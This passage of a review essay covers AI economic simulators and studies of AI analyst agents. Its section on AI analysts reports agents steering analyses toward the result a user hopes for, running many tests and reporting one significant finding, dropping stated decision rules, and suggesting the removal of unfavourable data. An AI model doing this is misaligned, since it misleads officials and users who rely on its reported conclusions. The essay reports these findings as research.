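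Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its simulated workers adapt to every policy. This answers half of the critique, since the workers don't carry habits from an old tax into a new one. But the size of their response still depends on how much they dislike work and how quickly extra money loses its value to them, and the researchers set both. Zheng and colleagues openly acknowledge this kind of limit and warn that their conclusions are not meant for the real world.

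Later simulators look more like real economies. *TaxAI* (2023) replaced the house-builders with households that save and pay taxes on income and assets, as in a standard economic model. Its ethics statement also warns against applying it rashly. *ADAGE* (2025) trained a government in a world based on TaxAI and found much higher welfare than with no taxes, a weak baseline since few governments are considering having none.

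### Language models as households and citizens

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026), which simulates wages and education subsidies, makes the usual argument for using language models. Older simulations gave each simulated person a fixed rule, but a language model can behave more like a real person. It can also react to situations nobody wrote a rule for, such as a subsidy that arrives the month after a divorce.

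How much the language model contributes depends on the prompt. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model the role of a worker choosing weekly hours. The prompt supplies the wage, the tax rate, the income needed for basic consumption, a measure of fatigue and a well-being score for each possible choice. If 30 hours scores 41, 40 hours scores 44 and 50 hours scores 43, the model only has to pick the highest score, which a spreadsheet could do. The worker's behaviour therefore comes entirely from the equation behind the scores. This simplicity is deliberate, because the paper uses the prompt as a benchmark.

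*EconAgent* (2024), by Nian Li and colleagues, left far more to the language model, which decided each month how much each simulated person would work and spend, given their age, job and some news about the economy. The resulting economy showed the textbook pattern in which wages grow more slowly when unemployment is high. This is encouraging, but language models are also trained on economics textbooks. The pattern may appear because the model responds as households do or because it learned the expected result from the textbooks, and the graph of wages and unemployment would look the same in both cases.

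Tests against real people have given mixed results. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, but they tended to exaggerate the size of those effects. GPT-4 did just as well on experiments that had not been published when its training ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain its accuracy.

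Language models do much worse at predicting individuals. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues gave a language model extensive data about each member of an American survey panel, then asked both the people and their "twins" the same new questions in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's.

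Too little variety among households can make a simulation inaccurate even when its averages are right. Suppose half of a country's households have no savings and the other half have $20,000 each. If every household loses $2,000 of income, the first half has to cut its spending at once. In a simulation where every household has about $10,000, the average is correct but nobody has to cut anything. A language model that makes every simulated household sensible and moderately well saved would therefore underestimate the severity of a recession.

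In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Yuan Gao and colleagues found a similar problem in a simple game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20 units. Most people ask for 17 or 18, because they expect the other player to undercut 20 as well. Most language models asked for 19 or 20, and neither different prompts nor extra training reliably produced the same distribution of answers as people give.

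Larooij and Törnberg reviewed the wider literature in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). They found that many studies judged their simulations by whether the behaviour seemed believable, which is a poor test of a system trained to write believable text. They concluded that language models may worsen the old problem of validating such simulations. Newer models may well do better than those tested, but a good score on survey questions doesn't show that a model can predict what people will do after ten years of a carbon tax, because a survey experiment measures an answer given within minutes.

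### Fast copies of slow models

A surrogate is a neural network that learns to reproduce another model's outputs from its inputs. *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one for CICERO-SCM, a Norwegian research institute's simple climate model, which calculates global temperature from emissions of several gases. The researchers trained the network on 20,000 emission pathways. The surrogate computed each step about 1,000 times faster than the original, with a typical error of 0.0004°C.

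Training simulated regions to choose climate policies by trial and error takes a very large number of steps, so the model has to run quickly. Using a faster model sped up the whole training process by more than 100 times, and the regions settled on the same policies as with the original model.

The 0.0004°C error is relative to CICERO-SCM, not the real climate, whose eventual response to doubled carbon dioxide is uncertain by more than a degree. A surrogate also copies the mistakes of the model it imitates, and may hide them. For example, a network trained on the FUND model might have smoothed out the extreme gains and losses that the division by zero produced, removing the most visible sign of the fault.

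Even so, the case for surrogates is the clearest of any of these designs, because anyone with the original model can check a surrogate against it. Faster runs would also have helped the critics of the older models. If one run takes a second, a million runs take more than 11 days, and a surrogate 1,000 times as fast needs about 17 minutes. An analyst could combine twenty damage functions with twenty discount rates, run thousands of random draws for each of the 400 pairs, and show a minister the same morning which disagreements matter. The analyst still has to think of the rival assumptions, and a surrogate trained on one model's equations can't supply another's.

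### A case study: Economic World Model

The system that Mi and colleagues presented in November 2026 joins learned households to a conventional economic model. In each simulated year it goes through these steps:

1. A neural network predicts how much each household spends and how many hours it works, based on facts such as its income and earlier spending.
2. A single firm turns capital and labour into output, using an equation of the same form as the one in DICE.
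3. The government taxes, spends and borrows, while a bank channels household deposits into business capital and government bonds.
4. Output that nobody consumes becomes investment, which adds to the following year's capital.

Mi and colleagues trained the household network on American survey interviews from 2014 to 2018 and tested it on interviews from 2020 to 2024. In the test years, the simulated and real distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9 per cent. To calculate the overlap, they sorted households into spending bands and added up the smaller of the real and simulated shares in each band. For example, if the real shares in three bands are 30, 50 and 20 per cent and the simulated shares are 25, 50 and 25 per cent, the overlap is 25 + 50 + 20, or 95 per cent.

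This figure is weak evidence of how households react to change. The network starts from what a household spent at an earlier interview and predicts only the change since then, so much of the predicted distribution comes from the earlier data. Swapping two households' predicted values would also leave the overlap unchanged. Predicting the changes themselves is a harder test. On the study's error measure, a forecast that gave every household the average change would score 1. The network scored 0.88 for spending and 0.94 for hours worked, so its error was about 12 and 6 per cent lower.

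Hours worked were also harder to predict in other ways. The simulated and survey distributions overlapped by only 78.0 per cent, largely because the network predicted too few people who don't work. In the survey, 24.1 per cent of people reported no hours, compared with 7.0 per cent in the simulation.

With the household network fixed, the team calibrated the model's other parameters, such as how much households value the future. A search program tried about 500 combinations to find the one that best matched American data for 2015 to 2019. The simulation includes random events, so each run differs slightly.

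| Years and runs | Error before calibration | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, runs used in the search | 1.87 | 1.03 | 45.1% |
| 2015–2019, new runs | 1.96 | 1.31 | 33.0% |
| 2020–2025 | 4.45 | 3.70 | 16.8% |

Calibration reduced error by 45.1 per cent in the runs used for the search but by 33.0 per cent in new runs of the same period, so part of the improvement came from fitting random variation in the original runs. Calibration still helped in 2020–2025, but the remaining error was nearly three times as large as in new runs of the earlier years. The pandemic explains much of that, but shocks of some kind are normal over the decades that matter for climate or pension policy.

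The model's forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual levels of output, consumption and productive capital. Each forecast covered only one year, and the team restarted the model from actual data and recalibrated it beforehand. American output grew by 2.9 per cent in 2023 and 2.8 per cent in 2024, so a forecast that assumed the previous year's growth would continue would have been within about 0.1 per cent for output.

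The model was much worse at predicting turning points. When Mi and colleagues ran it forward from 2014, it missed the fall in output in 2020. No economic model could have predicted a virus, so they also imposed a shock by cutting working hours by 8 per cent for that year. Simulated output then fell by 3.3 per cent and recovered by 5.2 per cent in 2021, close to the real recovery of 6.1 per cent. Simulated consumption recovered by only 3.1 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent in reality.

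Mi and colleagues also compared their model with one that the economist Mark Gertler published in 1999. In both, they raised government debt to 180 per cent of yearly output by 2018 and later brought it back down. In both models, people at first consumed more and total investment fell. But in Gertler's model business capital shrank and output fell by 0.5 per cent, while in theirs capital was unchanged and output rose by 0.1 per cent. A finance minister would want to know which model is right, but Mi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot show this, because nobody has observed an economy that followed that path.

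### A gain that exists only in the simulator

In their last experiment, Mi and colleagues asked a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to choose taxes that would maximise output. The model either chose directly or proposed several tax policies, tried each in the economic simulator and picked the best. The second method led to 10.29 per cent more output by 2025 with an epidemic in 2020, and 8.89 per cent more without one.

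The experiment used the same simulator to help choose the taxes and to evaluate the result, which gave the method that had already used the simulator an advantage over the other. The experiment usefully shows that a language model can use a simulator to get better results in that simulator. It doesn't show that a government would gain 10 per cent, or gain at all, and the paper consistently calls the gain "simulated GDP".

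Searching also favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten policies are equally good, and the simulator's estimate of each has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the one that looks best will look about 3 points better than it is. With a hundred policies, the gap is about 5 points. Averaging over several random runs, as Mi and colleagues did, reduces the error from chance but not the error from wrong equations, which is the same in every run.

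Almost the whole gain depends on how strongly people respond to lower taxes by working more. The chosen taxes were generally lower and less progressive, and by 2025 people in the epidemic scenario worked 15.28 per cent more hours than under the directly chosen taxes. With the exponent of 0.7 that DICE uses for labour, those extra hours alone would raise output by about 10.5 per cent. However, the household network's predictions were worst for hours worked. A better test would score the chosen taxes in a rival model, or compare the response in hours with what happened after real tax changes.

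The language model's choices also depended on the goal. The table compares its choices in the case without an epidemic with those the same model made directly for the same goal.

| Goal | What the simulator led it to choose | Hours worked | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, through taxes | Lower, less progressive income tax | +13.29% | +8.89% |
| Welfare, through taxes | Higher, more progressive income tax | −12.39% | −11.11% |
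| Output, through pensions | Later retirement, lower contributions | +3.10% | +2.05% |
| A larger pension fund | Contributions of 17.5% instead of 9.4% | −3.41% | −2.47% |

With the welfare goal, simulated welfare rose by 34.40 per cent. An official could use the same simulator to justify either a tax cut or a tax rise by changing a single line of the instructions. Mi and colleagues report both results, so readers can see the choice of goal. If a summary gave only the recommended tax rate, that choice would be as hard to spot as the discount rate behind a carbon price.

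### DeepMind's ranking of 24 policies

Google DeepMind has applied AI to policy over an even longer horizon. Its 2026 paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies that governments could adopt if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, displaces large numbers of workers. It assesses them in futures that range from mild disruption to a "post-labour asymptote", in which the economy hardly needs human work.

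The paper recommends a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people with low earnings receive money from the tax office. For example, a government might guarantee everyone $12,000 a year and tax all earnings at 40 per cent. Someone who earns nothing receives $12,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives a net $4,000, and anyone who earns more than $30,000 pays net tax.

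The abstract describes the method only as "an automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". The agents could play citizens, act as expert judges, or run an economic model, and each role would need a different check. Simulated citizens should behave like real ones, and artificial judges should agree with human experts where the experts have good evidence. No such check is possible at the far end of the paper's range, because most work has not yet disappeared in any country.

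The ranking also depends on which futures and policies are on the list. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available policy in that future, and a least-regret rule usually picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose retraining scores 10 in a mild future and 2 in a severe one, while income payments score 7 and 8. The largest regret is 6 for retraining and 3 for payments, so the rule picks payments. If the severe future were left off the list, the rule would pick retraining.

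Adding a wage subsidy that scores 14 in the mild future and 0 in the severe one changes the largest regrets to 6 for retraining, 7 for payments and 8 for the subsidy. Retraining becomes the recommended policy, although the scores for retraining and payments have not changed. An analyst using this rule could therefore change the recommendation by adding a policy that nobody would adopt. Choosing a policy that does tolerably well in every future is sensible where probabilities are guesswork, but readers need the whole table of scores to judge the result.

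*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on democratic empowerment, welfare, durability across scenarios and feasibility. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, and the essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view. Naming the criteria makes the value judgements much easier to find than they are in Negishi weights. Someone still has to decide how much feasibility a government should give up for a gain in democratic empowerment, and that decision would be just as political if an AI agent scored the policies.

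### Readable tables and learned behaviour

Learned behaviour can make models less crude. DICE treats the whole world as one consumer, so it can't show that a carbon tax costs a rural driver more than someone who takes the train to work. A simulation with thousands of different households can show this, if they differ in the ways real households do.

Researchers can also test a learned part of a simulation against data not used to train it, a check that many of World3's tables never had. Meadows and colleagues guessed how pollution shortens lives and had no separate data to check the guess. Mi and colleagues compared their network's output with data from thousands of households not used to train it and found that it underestimates the number of people without work.

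However, when a test reveals a fault, the cause is harder to find in a neural network than in World3. A doctor who thinks World3's table for health services is too steep can change one of its nine values and rerun the model. In the network that predicts working hours, changing a single weight to correct one kind of household would also alter the behaviour of all the others.

Analysts can recover something like a table by varying one input and recording the network's outputs, but the curve for a retired couple may look nothing like the curve for a student. With ten inputs and five values for each, there are nearly 10 million combinations to examine. The conventional half of a system such as Economic World Model remains as readable as DICE.

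Simulations built on language models can also be hard to repeat. Hayes rebuilt World3 from a program that the MIT team had printed nearly forty years earlier. But if a company withdraws the language model behind a simulation and never releases its weights, nobody can run that simulation again, even with every prompt on record.

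## Tests of AI analysts: instructions, built-in values and conclusions

Researchers can test how instructions affect an AI system's conclusions by giving it the same data and question hundreds of times and changing only the instructions. Nobody can rerun the work on the 1.5°C pathways this way to see how they would have looked if governments had hoped for a different answer. In 2026, several teams ran such tests on AI agents, which are language models that write and run their own code. The agents analysed surveys, sports records and hospital prices, not the climate of 2100. But damage functions and simulated households rest on analyses of this kind, so a bias in those analyses could enter a long-range model before anyone runs it.

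### Five instructions for one analysis

Skilled people disagree about the same data even without a client to please. In a study published in 2018, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. (A result is usually called significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time without a real effect.) Allen and Peterson point out in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) that the teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds.

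Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents the football data, data from a trial of how AI assistance affects the time programmers need, and American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their political label. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, and the agents chose everything else, such as which records to drop and which other influences to allow for.

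Each agent also received one of five personas describing the analyst it should act as. Three described a neutral analyst, one who suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one who was already convinced that it was true. Another told the agent to search exhaustively for the most favourable result it could defend. The last gave the same instructions and added a paragraph in capitals that ended "I DONT CARE HOW".

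A separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then checked the full record of every run for faults such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity, and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. Agents with the last persona supported the hypothesis more often than the sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Removing the runs that failed the audit narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

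| Persona | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Sceptical | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Convinced | 22% |
| Told to search for support | 53% |
| Told to search, in capitals | 57% |

Agents told to find support unsurprisingly found more of it, but few officials would write such an instruction. Most users do have a belief, so it is reassuring that the sceptical and convinced personas differed only modestly. The auditor also caught much of the worst work. But more than two-fifths of the runs under the search instructions still passed, and readers of those reports would have had little reason to suspect them.

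### How defensible choices add up to a wanted answer

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a stated belief can be enough to sway an AI analyst's conclusions. They took four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they gave opposing beliefs to two groups of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result. On all four questions, each group's reported results leaned towards its assigned belief.

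The complete logs show how this happened. For the immigration question, an agent went through roughly these steps:

1. It ran a simple comparison across countries. Agents on both sides found a small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. One with the anti-immigration belief took this as a finding. One with the pro-immigration belief wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds", and decided to compare each country with itself over time.
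2. It chose a measure of immigration. The share of residents born abroad and the yearly flow of migrants are both reasonable measures, but the first usually gave negative results and the second more often gave positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents.
3. It chose the countries, the survey years, the other influences to allow for, and which of six questions about welfare to use.
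4. It repeated this for ten rounds of ten analyses, with all its earlier results in view.
5. It picked one of the 100 analyses as its main finding.

In the first round the two groups' average results were nearly identical. The gap widened with each round, and again when the agents chose what to report. Not every step helped a pro-immigration agent. Comparing countries with themselves, for instance, made a negative result slightly more likely across the thousands of analyses the team logged.

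Small choices can add up to a large effect when they all push in one direction. Suppose an analyst makes five choices, each between two defensible options, one that raises the estimate by 0.4 percentage points and one that lowers it by the same amount. There are 32 possible analyses. Tossing a coin for each choice will usually give a result within about 0.9 points of zero, but always taking the higher option gives +2 points and always taking the lower one gives −2. Choosing in one direction every time tunes the result to a wanted outcome, although no single step looks wrong. Vermeulen and de Jongh removed World3's collapse in much the same way, with three changes of 10 per cent that all pushed in one direction.

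Reviewers mostly accepted the results. GPT-5.4, working from a summary of each final analysis, found no major error in 137 of 160. Human experts, who didn't know an AI had done the work, reviewed 40 of them, and a majority passed 31. The experts often disagreed, so a pass is fairly weak evidence of quality. They also saw only the chosen analysis, not the 99 others.

Human researchers had already shown the same tendency with the same immigration data. Among 42 teams, those for and against immigration differed by 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point. The gap between the AI groups was 2.0 points, or 72 per cent of the human gap. But the AI groups differed much more in the statistical strength of their results. Their average z-scores (an estimate divided by its standard error, the typical size of its random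 error) were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human groups. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries to remove any real link with support for welfare, a gap of 0.8 points remained. Each AI run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

### A change in the verdict but not in the numbers

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the same surveys and reached a more favourable result. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5), running each 20 times per instruction. With a neutral instruction, both gave estimates close to those of human teams. Claude Code supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare in 10 per cent of runs and Codex in 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of human teams. Claude Code was also more thorough, producing about 53 estimates per run,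 compared with about 16 per human team.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they strongly believed the hypothesis. The average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 for both systems. Human teams opposed to immigration averaged −0.013, and neutral teams averaged −0.001.

This seems to contradict Miao and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Their agents had to try 100 varied analyses, received a reminder of their perspective before every round, and chose one result at the end. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all their agents' estimates, so they did not measure the effect of choosing one. The models also differed, and 20 runs could be too few to detect a small shift. Most likely, a belief has little effect on an agent's estimates when the agent works freely, and much more when the agent must search widely and then choose one result. Nobody has yet tested this by varying these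 features one at a time.

When explicitly instructed to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, while Codex's support rose only from 3 runs to 5. Claude Code's estimates changed little, however, as the share that were significantly negative rose from 19 to 26 per cent.

The rule for reaching a conclusion changed. In neutral runs, Claude Code often committed itself beforehand to a test such as "at least four of the six results must be negative and significant", and half of its reports quoted the rule. Under the new instruction, only 2 of 20 reports quoted one. Without a rule, the agent could describe mixed results as support. Someone who read the tables would have learned roughly the truth, but many officials read only the conclusion, which would have misled them.

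People do this too. Among the 73 human teams that first studied the question, the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions. *The Limits to Growth* also drew bolder conclusions than its authors said World3 could support.

### What happens when a user hopes for a result

Most users don't assign a persona, but many reveal which answer they want. Allen and Peterson tested this with 14 models and data on 50 hospitals, some of which merged. They had invented the data, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in three others, and a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find a rise of about 2 per cent. Some prompts asked the model to determine the effect of the mergers. Others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or stated the opposite aim.

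The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates the most when the user wanted a particular result. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that the same skill helps a model find the right method and detect what the user wants. The pattern held when they relabelled the hospitals as shops.

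The test probably overstates the problem. The prompts expressed a hope for a particular effect, but then also told the model to use the data "to show this effect". Allen and Peterson also recorded every conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. A model that found 2 per cent both times, but dismissed it as insignificant the second time, would therefore seem to have changed its estimate even though it had found the same number.

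Some evidence comes from ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff interpret A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a product to different customers and compares the results. The staff usually hoped for a positive result, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested leaving out days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether the new version came out significantly ahead in any seven-day period. Another asked for valid reasons to remove a date that stood in the way of a positive result. The paper doesn't give a rate for the agent's suggestions, so they could be common or rare.

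*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Samuel Asher and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex four published political science datasets that showed little or no effect. Both systems kept their estimates stable under ordinary requests and rejected direct demands for significant results as scientific misconduct. When the same request was framed as reporting the bounds of uncertainty, both searched for larger estimates. They inflated results more where the research design left more choices open. The refusals therefore seem to depend on how a request is worded as well as on what it would do, and a client who sincerely wants the upper end of a range might trigger the same search.

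Balani and Panda's own test gave a language model written summaries of results, with no raw data to search. The model rarely presented a result as better than it was, even when asked to make the strongest positive case. It did so in only 5 of 480 responses across all instructions. When the summary showed that something else explained an apparent effect, no instruction changed the model's factual conclusion.

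Asking for brutal criticism did more harm. The model cast doubt on a real and strong effect in 29 of 30 responses, compared with none when the request was neutral. Someone who asks an AI system to be ruthless about a sound climate study may therefore get an unfair verdict, and may trust it because harsh criticism sounds more honest than flattery.

The newest models in these tests still searched for results when users asked for something striking. For *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) created datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". If the agents had chosen one test in advance, about 5 per cent of runs would have produced a significant result. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 per cent of runs, and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent.

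If there are no real effects, the chance that at least one of k independent tests is significant at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 54 per cent for 15 tests and 88 per cent for 41. An agent can run 41 tests in minutes. Some agents corrected their results for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

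Results on real data were better but uneven. Gunsilius and colleagues reran agents on random parts of a well-known minimum wage study to see whether the agents changed their method when it gave weaker results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose its analysis when the result looked favourable. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna was 2.4 times as likely to do so, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search.

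These studies show no clear trend. Allen and Peterson found that newer models were easier to sway, but the newest they tested was GPT-5.2. Among later models, GPT-5.5 held steady in a test where Claude Opus 4.7 did not, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 held steady in one where GPT-6.1-Sol did not. A percentage measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to how its successor will behave. But any analyst, human or AI, who tries many methods and reports one has more chances to find a particular result than an analyst who tries only one.

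### First attempts and a preference for one's own work

An agent can also go wrong by searching too little. Codex stopped after only two estimates in 3 of the 20 neutral runs that Alizadeh and colleagues gave it. Such a result depends on whichever assumptions the agent tried first, though it isn't tuned to a wanted answer. A long-range model contains hundreds of such assumptions.

AI reviewers have a different weakness. Balani and Panda cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which found that language models acting as judges can favour their own output. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit other runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Miao and colleagues deliberately chose a reviewer model from a different company.

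AI agents do best when someone else has made the analytical choices. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 published papers, with the original data and code, and concluded that they were becoming reliable at carrying out established analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues found that both systems exactly reproduced a paper's published figures when they had its code. Without the code, Claude Code fully matched fewer than 1 per cent of the figures, though both systems usually got the direction and significance right. The paper didn't report several choices, such as how missing incomes were handled, so the agents had to guess. On this evidence, an AI system could have rerun DICE or World3 very well for the critics, but would have had more difficulty deciding what to change.

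### What language models appear to value

Whoever writes an AI analyst's instructions can see them, but the model may also have leanings from its training that no user asked for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for such leanings by repeatedly asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, then using the choices to score each outcome. Larger models chose more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. Both countries are rich, so concern for the poor can't explain the difference.

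The ratio is less solid than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the score for saving N people in a country follows

score = a × ln(N) + b,

where a measures how strongly the choices respond to the number of people and b how much they favour the country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of (difference in b ÷ a). Suppose b differs by 0.23. The exchange rate is then 1.26 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1. A slight preference can therefore produce a shocking ratio when the model mostly ignores the numbers. That would be a fault too, and a serious one in an adviser on public health, but a different fault from thinking Americans worth a tenth as much.

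Critics doubt that such tests measure stable values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about values shift with small changes in format. They also argued that a test that doesn't let a model rate two options as equal can create preferences the model wouldn't otherwise show. This objection seems right about the exact ratios, but it offers less reassurance about AI advice, because an adviser whose values change with the layout of the question is also hard to rely on.

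For long-range policy, the most important trade-off is between the present and the future. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between money now and more money later, its choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay grows. For example, a hyperbolic discounter might value $1 in t years at 1/(1 + 0.1t) dollars, which is 91 cents after one year and 9 cents after a century. Discounted at a constant 10 per cent a year, the dollar a century away would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent. But a preference about payments to one person is weak evidence of how a model would weigh harm to people not yet born, and GPT-4o is now several generations old.

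Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor the studies of AI analysts tested whether a model states its discount rate when asked to recommend a long-range policy. Sea walls that cost $100 billion now and prevent $1 trillion of damage in a hundred years are worth building at a discount rate of 1 per cent but not at 4 per cent. An AI system that recommends them without naming a rate has left out the assumption that decides the answer. Researchers could easily test for this by asking many models for such recommendations and counting how often they state a rate.

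## How people and governments respond to advice from models and AI

A missing discount rate does little harm if the official who reads the advice notices that it is missing. But people sometimes follow a machine's advice despite better evidence against it (automation bias), or reject the advice when it is the better guide (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the output of the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

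### Following wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent. The cadets had some training in AI, but they had also chosen a military career and took the test three years later than the comparison group, so training may not explain the difference.

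Both groups supposedly rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure almost certainly overstates algorithm aversion. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so people would have had to reject roughly nine-tenths of it to reach 45 per cent. The count seems to include everyone who kept their first answer, even when that answer already agreed with the advice.

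Medical experts were misled by bad advice more often than the cadets but less often than the comparison group. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assisted estimates, they changed their minds 67 times about whether the share was above 25 per cent. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so bad advice misled them in about 7 per cent of the estimates. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

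Artificial tests may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. In all four without it, experts did tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the others relied on online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Officials reviewing a climate report may also leave mistakes uncorrected, because correcting them could take weeks on top of their other work.

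Officials also rarely learn whether long-range advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how such feedback affects trust. People answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Their trust began high and fell only when they saw mistakes. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to trust reliable AI advisers 67 per cent of the time and unreliable ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, an AI adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and one that was always right did no better.

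AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance, even though admitting it is often the right response to deep uncertainty. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked questions about small visual details in films that their language model nearly always answered incorrectly. In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 44 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent with it. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 points, while correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

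When participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, the share of correct answers with AI rose to 17 per cent, but hardly anyone went back to saying "I don't know". However, Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose bad advice, and the same readiness to answer would be sensible with an accurate adviser.

### Exact figures, explanations and warnings

People treat precision as a sign of knowledge. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people took a precise estimate to mean that the adviser was confident. This is reasonable in conversation, since someone who says that a train leaves at 9.42 has probably looked it up. But a computer prints as many digits as its programmer requests, so the precision of a model's carbon price doesn't show how much anyone knows about it. The experiments tested human advice, so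 the effect may be weaker or stronger with AI.

Officials may leave out ranges because they fear losing credibility, but that fear seems exaggerated. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people. Stating uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when done in words rather than numbers.

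*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which explanations made people rely more on AI without improving the decisions they made with it. Access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust when the sources gave weak support. For example, a reference to the Potsdam Institute's paper in *Nature* would have seemed like strong support before the journal retracted the paper.

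General warnings have a different weakness in that they don't help people identify which answers are wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk made people trust AI less for health information but left them just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it. More specific information may work better for people who know how to use it. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. The comparison group changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

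### Persuasion by volume

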